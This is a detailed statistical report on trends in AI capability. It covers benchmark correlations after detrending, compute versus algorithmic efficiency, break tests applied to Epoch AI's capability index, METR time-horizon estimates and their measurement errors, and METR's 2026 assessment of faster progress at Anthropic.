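If $\beta$ is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. Costa's estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dropping any one system gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.275. Taken at face value, the 1.206 estimate means that each doubling on the old suite becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 207 days would fall to 172 days with no change in the models.

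The effect on METR's long-run trend seems to have been much smaller. The doubling time since 2019 fell from 207 days in the original paper to 197 days on the new suite, though the two figures cover different sets of models. Costa's regression also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide margins of error. By Costa's calculation, seven systems give 80% power only if the true slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

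The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of test. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in raw percentages, 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages, and 0.98 on the logit scale, which stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. Depending on the scale, the same twelve scores can therefore appear to change twice as fast on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, or at about the same rate.

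Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. Costa chose systems partly because they would be useful for the planned compute analysis, so another selection would give different percentages. The lack of compute figures for recent closed models is less likely to depend on the sample, because outsiders can't collect figures that developers don't publish.

### Taking the date out of benchmark scores

If benchmarks correlate only because everything improves with time, then the correlation should disappear once the effect of time is gone. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The steps were:

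1. For each benchmark, fit a straight line to the scores against release date.
2. Subtract the line, which leaves the amount by which each model beats or misses the typical score for its date.
3. Correlate these leftovers between benchmarks.

Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in benchmark scores. Removing this trend still left all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks positive. They averaged 0.71, which Krakauer compares with 0.82 before detrending. The correlation was strongest between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.90) and weakest between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (0.47). A version of the analysis with four benchmarks and 22 models gave an average of 0.75.

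The true fall was probably somewhat larger, because 0.82 is also the figure that Krakauer reports for a different set of eight benchmarks. Another result in the paper allows a check. The first **principal component** is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. If $K$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, its share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

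For the five benchmarks, Krakauer reports a share of 90% before detrending and 77% after. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.87 and 0.71, so the like-for-like fall is closer to 0.16 than to 0.11. Whichever figure is used, most of the correlation remains after detrending.

This is good evidence against a purely spurious link. If only the date connected two benchmarks, a model that did unusually well for its date on one would be no more likely than others to do well on the second. In these data, such models usually did well on both.

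But subtracting a straight line doesn't remove every effect of time. Benchmark scores tend to follow S-shaped curves, and fitting a line to several similar curves leaves similar deviations in all of them. Persistent deviations could also agree by chance. If the deviations on each benchmark made one long swing in a random direction, all five would swing the same way one time in 16, so ten positive correlations between them are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

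Models released close together provide a better test, because their release dates can't explain much of the difference between them. Krakauer found that the first component still captured 77% of the variation across seven models released between April and September 2024. The paper's significance test gives a probability of 0.0001 for a result that strong, but it treats the models as independent, and models from the same developer often share data and methods. Even allowing for this, release dates alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

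The models could still share something other than broad ability. A developer that trains heavily on problems like those in popular benchmarks would beat the trend on all five, and so would one that built a larger model. Detrending can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for how models will perform on real work.

The sample is also too small for finer conclusions. With 19 independent models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened, because the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. But each figure comes from only seven models, so the difference could depend on which models had complete scores.

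A change-point test in the same paper detects a shift in early 2024 (p = 0.004). The test uses a window that expands by one model at a time, so successive values share almost all their data. Krakauer acknowledges this and adds that the test can't distinguish a trend from a sudden change. Only four models in the newest group, from September 2024 onwards, had scores on even the four-benchmark set, which is too few to test whether a second kind of ability had emerged.

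The study supports a real link between benchmarks, but it does not involve compute or time horizons. Extending its conclusion to them would require the same analysis on models that have all three measurements.

### Why compute and the calendar are hard to separate

Developers have used more compute each year, and they have also found better ways to use it. Ho and colleagues describe both effects with one equation:

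$$C = k\ln F + b.$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability score, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the benefit from more compute and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. Suppose that $\ln F$ grows by $g$ a year and $b$ by $a$ a year. Capability then grows by

$$G = kg + a$$

a year. The historical trend reveals $G$ and $g$, but many combinations of $k$ and $a$ give the same total. Real compute doesn't grow perfectly steadily, so its departures from trend provide some information, though not much. If log compute and release date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each one's effect is 3.2 times what it would be if they were unrelated.

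Researchers usually express improvements in methods as **algorithmic efficiency**, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In this model it is $e^{a/k}$. A small change in $k$ affects it in two ways, because a lower $k$ means that more of the capability growth is attributed to methods and that each unit of that growth is equivalent to more compute. The table assumes capability growth of 0.55 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and a fivefold annual rise in compute, the middle of Sarma and colleagues' range.

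| Benefit from compute, $k$ | Share of growth due to compute | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29% | 49-fold |
| 0.12 | 35% | 20-fold |
| 0.168 | 49% | 5-fold |
| 0.20 | 59% | 3-fold |

Every row fits the same steady history equally well. To choose between them, Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They found three suitable families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with four models. The average $k$ was 0.168, which gave a central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain a year.

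The estimated gain varied considerably between model families, from fourfold for LLaMA 2 and fivefold for the original LLaMA models to 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1. Once the statistical error in each estimate is included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

Other estimates range from about threefold a year to between 16- and 60-fold. Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's outputs and so benefit from compute not counted in their own total. Including these models would make efficiency seem to improve faster. Ho and colleagues' central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when it followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

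Separating the effects of compute and methods matters most if growth in compute slows. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with no growth in compute. By their conversion to time horizons, the doubling time would be 7.5 months instead of 4.1, with a range of 4.5 months to almost two years. Anyone forecasting when a threshold will be crossed can ignore this uncertainty only by assuming that compute and methods will keep improving together as they have in the past.

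### Experiments that vary compute

In controlled experiments, researchers choose the amount of compute, which separates its effect from that of other changes over time. These experiments usually measure **loss**, the error a model makes when predicting the next piece of text.

Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known results on compute and loss, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Loss falls as a power of compute, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always cuts loss by about the same percentage. If the power were −0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would reduce loss by 11%. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, so a causal effect of compute on loss is one of the best-supported links between AI indicators.

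The link from loss to benchmark scores is less regular, partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Suppose each problem on a benchmark has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Steady improvement in the skill produces a sudden jump in the score. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which new abilities that seemed to appear abruptly were found to improve smoothly once the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

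The benefit of more compute also depends on the training recipe. In Ho and colleagues' estimates, ten times as much compute raised the capability score by 0.46 units among LLaMA 2 models but by only 0.28 among LLaMA 3.1 models. Those gains equal about ten months and six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The LLaMA families weren't designed as experiments, and four models is a small sample, but the difference suggests that a rule fitted to one generation can be badly wrong for the next.

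Scores also depend on the compute a model uses while answering, which training compute doesn't include. Costa points to evidence that testing every model with the same fixed compute budget can understate some systems or change their ranking. Reasoning models use more tokens per task, so a historical chart of scores against training compute makes some gains from longer answers look like gains from training. An experiment can separate the two effects by holding the answering budget constant, but historical scores combine them.

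## Has capability growth sped up? Evidence from break tests

A test for acceleration compares two lines with different slopes against the null hypothesis of a single line with a constant growth rate. With so few records, the result depends on how the analyst chose the date of the change, how long deviations from the trend last, and which models come first in the series.

### Searching for a break date

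The usual model joins two straight lines at a break date $\tau$:

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,(t-\tau)_+ + e_t.$$

The term $(t-\tau)_+$ is zero before the break and counts the time since the break afterwards. The slope is therefore $b$ before the break and $b+c$ after it, and the null hypothesis is that $c$ is zero. Let $RSS_1$ be the sum of squared residuals from a single line and $RSS_2$ the sum from the joined lines. The test statistic is

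$$F = \frac{RSS_1 - RSS_2}{RSS_2/(n-4)}.$$

With 17 points and a break date fixed in advance, $F$ exceeds about 4.7 only 5% of the time if growth is constant and the errors are independent.

Analysts rarely fix the break date in advance. They try many dates and keep the one that fits best, which is the one with the largest $F$ statistic. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so trying a thousand dates is equivalent to running far fewer than a thousand independent tests, but still more than one.

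Davies (1977, 1987) analysed the underlying problem, that standard theory doesn't apply because the break date has no meaning if there is no break. Andrews (1993) calculated critical values for the test based on the largest $F$ over all candidate dates, now known as the **sup-F test**. For one coefficient, with the first and last tenths of the sample excluded as candidate dates, the 5% critical value in a long series is roughly 9, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance.

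Andrews's values assume predictors that don't trend, and a capability series is regressed on time itself. A bound of the kind Davies proposed can replace them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed,

$$p_{\text{searched}} \le p_{\text{fixed}} + \frac{L}{\pi}\left(\frac{RSS_2}{RSS_1}\right)^{(n-4)/2},$$

where $L$ is an angle that measures how much the shape of the bent line changes as the break moves across the candidate dates. For a long, evenly spaced series without its outer tenths, $L$ is 3.8 and the critical value is about 6.8. This is lower than Andrews's value because two bent lines with nearby breaks are so alike. With only 17 points, uncertainty about the size of the errors pushes the critical value back up to almost 9.

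### Breaks made by persistence

These critical values still assume independent errors. A random walk with constant drift has slow and fast stretches that a bent line can fit, even though the underlying growth rate never changes. In *Spurious Break* (1995), Nunes, Kuan and Newbold showed that when deviations from trend follow a random walk, the search tends to find a break in the middle of the sample even if none exists.

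Perron and Yabu (2009) proposed a test that is valid whether shocks fade or last. In outline:

1. For each candidate date, fit the bent line and estimate $\rho$, the persistence of the deviations from it.
2. If $\rho$ is within $1/\sqrt n$ of 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract $\rho$ times the previous value from every value, do the same to the predictors, and test $c$ on the result.
4. Combine the statistics from all the dates into an average that gives most weight to the largest.

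When $\rho$ is 1, the third step turns levels into changes, so the test compares average growth before and after the break. With 17 readings, the rule treats any persistence above 0.76 as permanent. The test assumes evenly spaced readings, but its main idea of comparing average changes also works with irregular dates.

### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

The best-known break test on AI capability uses the ECI. Epoch AI refitted the index to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set records. It then tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration in October 2024, of 40%.

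Epoch compared the bent line with a single line using two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower is better for both. With $k$ fitted parameters, they are

$$AIC = n\ln\frac{RSS}{n} + 2k, \qquad BIC = n\ln\frac{RSS}{n} + k\ln n.$$

The AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the bent one, and the BIC was 50.4 and 47.0 respectively. Epoch calculated that the BIC difference corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break.

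The AIC difference of 5.2 includes a penalty of 4 for two extra parameters, so $17\ln(RSS_1/RSS_2) = 9.2$ and $RSS_1/RSS_2 = 1.72$. The bent line has an R-squared of 0.965, so the single line has an R-squared of 0.94 and its slope has a t-statistic of 15.4. If shocks are permanent, which is the least favourable assumption about persistence, the correction for 17 points divides the t-statistic by about 5. That leaves a t-statistic of about 3, so growth is still significant.

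The break statistic is (1.72 − 1) × 13 = 9.3, almost twice the threshold for a date fixed in advance. With Epoch's actual release dates, $L$ is 3.7 and the threshold for a date chosen by searching the data is about 8.7, which the statistic narrowly exceeds. The probability of a statistic this large arising by chance is less than 1% for a fixed date and about 4% for a searched one.

A lower BIC is weaker evidence than this because BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. By the same bound, a bent line could have the lower BIC in up to 17% of series like this one when growth is constant and errors are independent. For AIC, the limit is 33%.

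Both calculations assume that deviations from the line are independent. Epoch published the scores behind its analysis, so we can also compare average changes, as Perron and Yabu's test does when shocks are permanent. The frontier rose by 9.9 points a year from the first record to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and by 16.6 points a year from then to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The difference is 6.7 points a year, with a standard error of 8.7. If shocks are permanent, the 17 records provide almost no evidence about whether growth changed.

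The large standard error comes mainly from the early records. Four of the 17 fall within the first 97 days, during which the frontier jumped from 104.0 to 118.6. Gopher, a DeepMind model, counts as a record only because it comes first in the data. The first three models also have very uncertain scores, with intervals 27 to 33 points wide, and Epoch itself advises caution about estimates from before 2023. Starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 removes those three and changes the result considerably:

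| Records used | Fitted slope before April 2024 | Fitted slope after | Break statistic, independent errors | Difference in average growth, permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 standard errors |
| 14, from GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 55 | 2.4 standard errors |

If the errors are independent, the shorter series is very strong evidence of acceleration. If the shocks are permanent, the estimate of 2.4 standard errors is suggestive but falls short of the roughly 3 needed when the break date is chosen by searching the data. The truth probably lies between these two columns, partly because measurement noise makes the shocks look larger than they are. Epoch says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 models, and these figures are consistent with that, since leaving out the first three models strengthens the case for acceleration. Still,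 those three models, from the winter of 2021–22, are poorly measured and have an uncomfortable amount of influence on the result.

A break test also compares only the shapes the analyst specifies. Another possibility is that growth was always 15.7 points a year, apart from a single pause between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 that set progress back by about 16 points, or a year. This model has as many parameters as Epoch's, and on the 17 records its BIC is 39.4, much better than Epoch's 47.0. Without the first three records, however, the acceleration fits better than the pause. If the pause model is right, growth since 2024 has been ordinary, and analysts need not look for the cause of an acceleration or ask whether it will last.

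### What records and resampling do to the interval

Epoch calculated a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up by resampling the models with replacement, recomputing the records and refitting the bent line each time. It also resampled the 17 records themselves 2,000 times. The bent line had a better AIC than the single line in 90% of those samples and a better BIC in about 80%.

Resampling individual points shows whether a result depends on a few of them, but not whether the same process would produce a similar result if run again. The bootstrap behind METR's doubling time has the same limitation. If a random walk happened to speed up halfway through, most resamples would keep the bend because each point keeps its date and accumulated shocks, so the method would support a break even though the underlying growth rate hadn't changed.

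Duplicate records cause a smaller problem. A resample of 17 records contains about 11 different ones on average, and AIC and BIC count the duplicates as new evidence, which favours the more complicated model.

The running maximum makes the interval harder to interpret because leaving out a record-setting model can lower the frontier but never raise it. GPT-4's original version scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next-best model before 2024 was its June 2023 version, at 121.9. More than a third of resamples omit the original version, and in those the frontier rises during 2023 instead of staying flat. Epoch's interval for the break date starts on March 17, 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, and ends in August 2024.

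Those two scores also show how measurement error can look like an acceleration. A score that is too high by chance sets a record that is hard to beat, so the frontier stays flat until real progress passes that score, and then it rises again. The original GPT-4's score has an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. If its true value was nearer to the June version's, measurement error produced part of the flat stretch before April 2024 and part of the contrast with the growth that followed.

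More frequent releases can also raise the frontier. If the scores of models released at about the same time follow a normal distribution, the best of five is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of twenty is 1.9 above. With a standard deviation of 5 points, going from five releases to twenty would add about 3.5 points to the frontier without improving the typical model. That is too little to explain a rise of 27 points since April 2024, but it is about half of the extra gain from one year of growth at the faster rate instead of the slower one.

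### Predicting data that the curve has not seen

A better test of acceleration is whether a curve that allows for it predicts later models' results more accurately. Extra flexibility always improves the fit to past data, but it often makes predictions worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves this way on four indicators: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

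The eight curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them are a line with one optional break, several smooth curves that steepen over time, and a "reasoning split" that fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The smooth curves fill a gap in Epoch's earlier study, which hadn't compared its break with gradual acceleration. For each curve, Epoch:

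1. fitted it to the data up to a cut-off date;
2. predicted all later values up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead;
3. moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process;
4. ranked the curves by their typical error at 6 months, a horizon it had chosen in advance.

On three of the four indicators, the evidence favoured acceleration over a single straight line. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch didn't settle on a growth rate.

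WeirdML was the only one of the four indicators for which a single straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that Epoch thinks recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks. The other three indicators focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Growth may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks.

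This is stronger evidence than a break test on past data, but it provides fewer separate confirmations than it might seem. The ECI evaluation starts in June 2024, so by April 2026 it contained at most three separate six-month periods. The METR evaluation contained four, the mathematics index three and WeirdML two. Moving the cut-off one observation at a time creates many more windows, but neighbouring windows contain mostly the same models. All the windows also concern a single episode, the arrival of reasoning models, and many of the same models contribute to all three accelerating indicators.

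Epoch repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways. Two of them turn the records into a value for every day, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a line between consecutive records. Daily values are useful because they stop a busy period of releases from counting more than a quiet one, but they add no information. The 17 records in Epoch's earlier study would become more than 1,400 daily values, and a standard error calculated as if these were independent would be about nine times too small.

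Epoch avoids that mistake. It checks whether the ranking still holds after removing any single record or, for daily data, any continuous block containing 10% of the days, and calls this an approximate check rather than a formal test. The four versions agree, which shows that the result doesn't depend on how Epoch prepared the data, but they aren't four separate tests.

All eight curves also describe a fixed path through time. The list leaves out a forecast that starts from the latest record and adds the average past growth, which is the natural alternative if shocks are permanent. If one large shock lifts a series permanently, a straight line fitted to the whole history will keep predicting values that are too low, and curves that bend upwards will beat it even if growth has returned to its old rate. Another useful alternative would have been a split with different levels but equal slopes.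 The estimate that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast suggests that the slope rose as well as the level, but the comparison didn't test that directly.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it would have only slightly underestimated the following year's frontier. They deliberately picked the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning models. Even a doubling of the growth rate has modest effects in its first year, so a speed-up is hard to confirm quickly.

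### How often the detector raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also measured how well a break test works when the right answer is known. They generated artificial benchmark scores from a known path of capability and estimated capability from the scores, as they had with real data. They fitted a bent line to the frontier and let the break date vary. If the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold, they counted this as an acceleration.

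When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the procedure detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, while the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The false alarms are more worrying. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the procedure still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the procedure never misses a real acceleration, an alarm multiplies the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study, not to prove them.

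On real data, the procedure found a break in April 2024, when capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of the two rates is between 1.95 and 1.96, just below the detector's threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm. The result matches Epoch's almost exactly, but the two studies aren't independent evidence because they use the same index and many of the same models.

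Ho and colleagues' simulation is a placebo test of the type described under "Tests for spurious predictability, and how they perform in short samples". Few other claims about AI acceleration come with such a test. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing better ones from research on time series and sequential testing.

### Nested start dates

METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons are 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. All three samples end with the same models, so an unusually strong last model raises all three rates, and it raises the rate from the shortest sample most. Doubling the last model's time horizon adds 0.08 doublings a year to the fitted slope for eleven evenly spaced models over six years, and 0.32 for seven over two years.

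Comparing separate periods is cleaner, but the result still depends on where the analyst divides them. In the original METR time horizons that Epoch published with its 2025 break test, GPT-4 Turbo set a record of 8.6 minutes in November 2023, which stood until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024. The analyst must decide which period includes those seven flat months.

If the plateau belongs to the later period, the doubling time fell from 189 days to 148, a speed-up of 1.3 times. If it belongs to the earlier one, the doubling time fell from 218 days to 103, a speed-up of 2.1 times. Both calculations use the same three horizons (0.04 minutes for GPT-2, 8.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5) and differ only in which period includes the plateau. Starting a sample in 2024 is much like the second calculation, because the sample then begins partway through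 the plateau. Errors in the individual horizons, discussed in "How measurement error and choice of curve affect time-horizon trends", add to this uncertainty.

Both versions show faster growth in the later period, which is some evidence of an acceleration. But the data don't determine whether the growth rate rose slightly or doubled.

The plateau also makes it unclear what kind of change took place. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum discussion of the trend, saw the 80% horizons stagnate after GPT-4, then improve rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback on their own attempts. After o3, the commenter saw a return to the earlier slope, but from a higher level. This is an informal reading of a chart, and it would imply a one-off gain, but a straight line fitted from 2024 onwards cannot distinguish that from lasting faster growth.

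### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The latest claim of an acceleration concerns one developer, Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

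The statistical estimate behind this judgement, 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's overall range is wider than that interval, as it should be, because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which version of the analysis is right. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative versions. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that the growth rate had hardly changed.

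Including models from all developers lowered the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The speed-up is the ratio of the recent growth rate to the earlier one, so the earlier rate matters as much as the recent one. If the estimated rate up to October 2025 was a quarter too low, a true speed-up of 1.4 would appear as 1.9. Infobae reports that METR raised the possibility that growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

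Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to newer models that were not yet public. The Indian Express identifies three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval. The unreleased models matter more for deciding between a steeper slope and a one-off step. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, scored far above the previous trend. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this could be a fluke, since one model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also lagged on the ECI and may have caught up. The high score could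 also reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward.

A made-up example shows which AI models can help distinguish faster growth from a one-time jump. Suppose an index, measured in years of progress at the old rate, gains 1.9 years in 12 months. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would produce this gain, and so would growth at the old rate plus a single jump of 0.9. If the jump comes halfway through the year, the two explanations agree at the start and end of the year but differ in between. Over the last six months, after the jump, faster growth adds 0.95, while growth at the old rate adds only 0.5. AI models from those six months therefore provide most of the evidence about which explanation is right.

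Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers it defensible to see a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress if only public models are counted. He thinks that reading is no longer possible once internal models are included.

The internal models are evidence against a single step, but three models trained within a few months of each other are weak evidence for a new slope. They come from one developer and probably share many methods, so their deviations from trend are likely to be correlated. Two steps in one year would also look much like a steeper slope. Under a random walk with large shocks, a year with two lucky jumps could easily precede a year with none.

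Inconsistent dating can also make growth look faster. Models are usually released some time after their training ends, so if an index dates older models by release but unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points shift earlier. In the example, a two-month shift would make 14 months of progress appear to take 12, and a true speed-up of 1.6 would appear as 1.9. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model and unreleased models from both periods. METR's data include an unreleased model from 2022.

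METR had evidence beyond the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion that progress has roughly doubled is therefore a well-informed judgement by people with unusual access rather than a reproducible test result.

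Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, notes METR's caveat that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade, and not to messier work. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, Infobae reports. That would be a reason to expect a lasting change in slope, but METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain.

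Another year of data should separate the two explanations much better. In the example, a lasting increase in slope would add 1.9 years of progress at the old rate over the following 12 months, while a step that is already over would add 1.0. On an index whose old rate was 15 points a year, the two would differ by more than 13 points, which is larger than the uncertainty in most recent ECI scores.

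## How measurement error and choice of curve affect time-horizon trends

Break tests treat each model's time horizon as a known number, but METR estimates it from pass-or-fail results on tasks whose recorded lengths are also estimates. Errors in either estimate can change the slope of the trend as well as the height of individual points.

### From test results to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues based their method on item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. Instead of estimating difficulty, they used the time a skilled person needs. A model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

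$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

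In March 2026, METR published a note on how modelling choices affect these estimates, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its main example. The model had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Its success rate therefore falls only from 80% to 50% as tasks become ten times longer, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On such a shallow curve, raising the success rate on long tasks by five percentage points would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 40%.

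### Errors that models share

Every model takes the same test, so if METR records a three-hour task as taking eight hours, all models that can sometimes solve it will get horizons that are slightly too long. A model with a five-minute horizon would almost certainly fail the task at either length, so its estimate barely changes. Errors are therefore most alike among models with similar horizons, which usually came out at around the same time. Like persistent shocks, these shared errors can push several neighbouring points above the trend together and bend the whole series.

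METR calculates confidence intervals for time horizons separately for each model, by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. The intervals therefore don't show whether the models' errors are unrelated or all in the same direction.

Suppose two models' time horizons each have a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction, or a standard error of about half a doubling. If their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.71 doublings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.32. METR similarly noted in a January 2026 piece on the limits of time horizons that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But an error in the longest tasks cancels only between models near the top of the range. It remains when comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-4, and such comparisons determine the slope of the trend.

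Repeated attempts at a task do little to reduce these errors. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that 83% of model–task pairs had the same result on every attempt, whereas about 60% would have if the attempts were independent. METR typically runs eight attempts per task, but these provide much less information than eight different tasks would.

### Several horizons for one model

The March note followed the correction of a mistake in METR's software. The software had penalized steep curves, a form of **regularization**, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the roughly 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, but not compared with the few doublings in a trend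 that starts in 2024.

Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The shape of the success curve is one source of uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks on which the logistic curve predicts near-certain success. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change only raised its scores. METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve, some of which cut the estimate by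 up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope $\beta$ for every model best predicted results on held-out task families.

The choice of tasks had a slightly larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced the horizon by 40%. Almost all of this reduction came from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

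Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Tasks recorded as very long are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping all lengths at eight hours reduced recent horizons by 10–15%.

METR also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This cut the Opus 4.6 estimate by 36%. The correction is very uncertain, because doubling the noise already in the data increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

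We can see how these choices affect a short-run trend by comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5, which came out six months earlier and has a time horizon of three hours by Lee's estimate.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6 horizon | Implied doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 h | 3.0 months |
| Same $\beta$ for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 4.1 months |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 4.5 months |
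| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.8 months |
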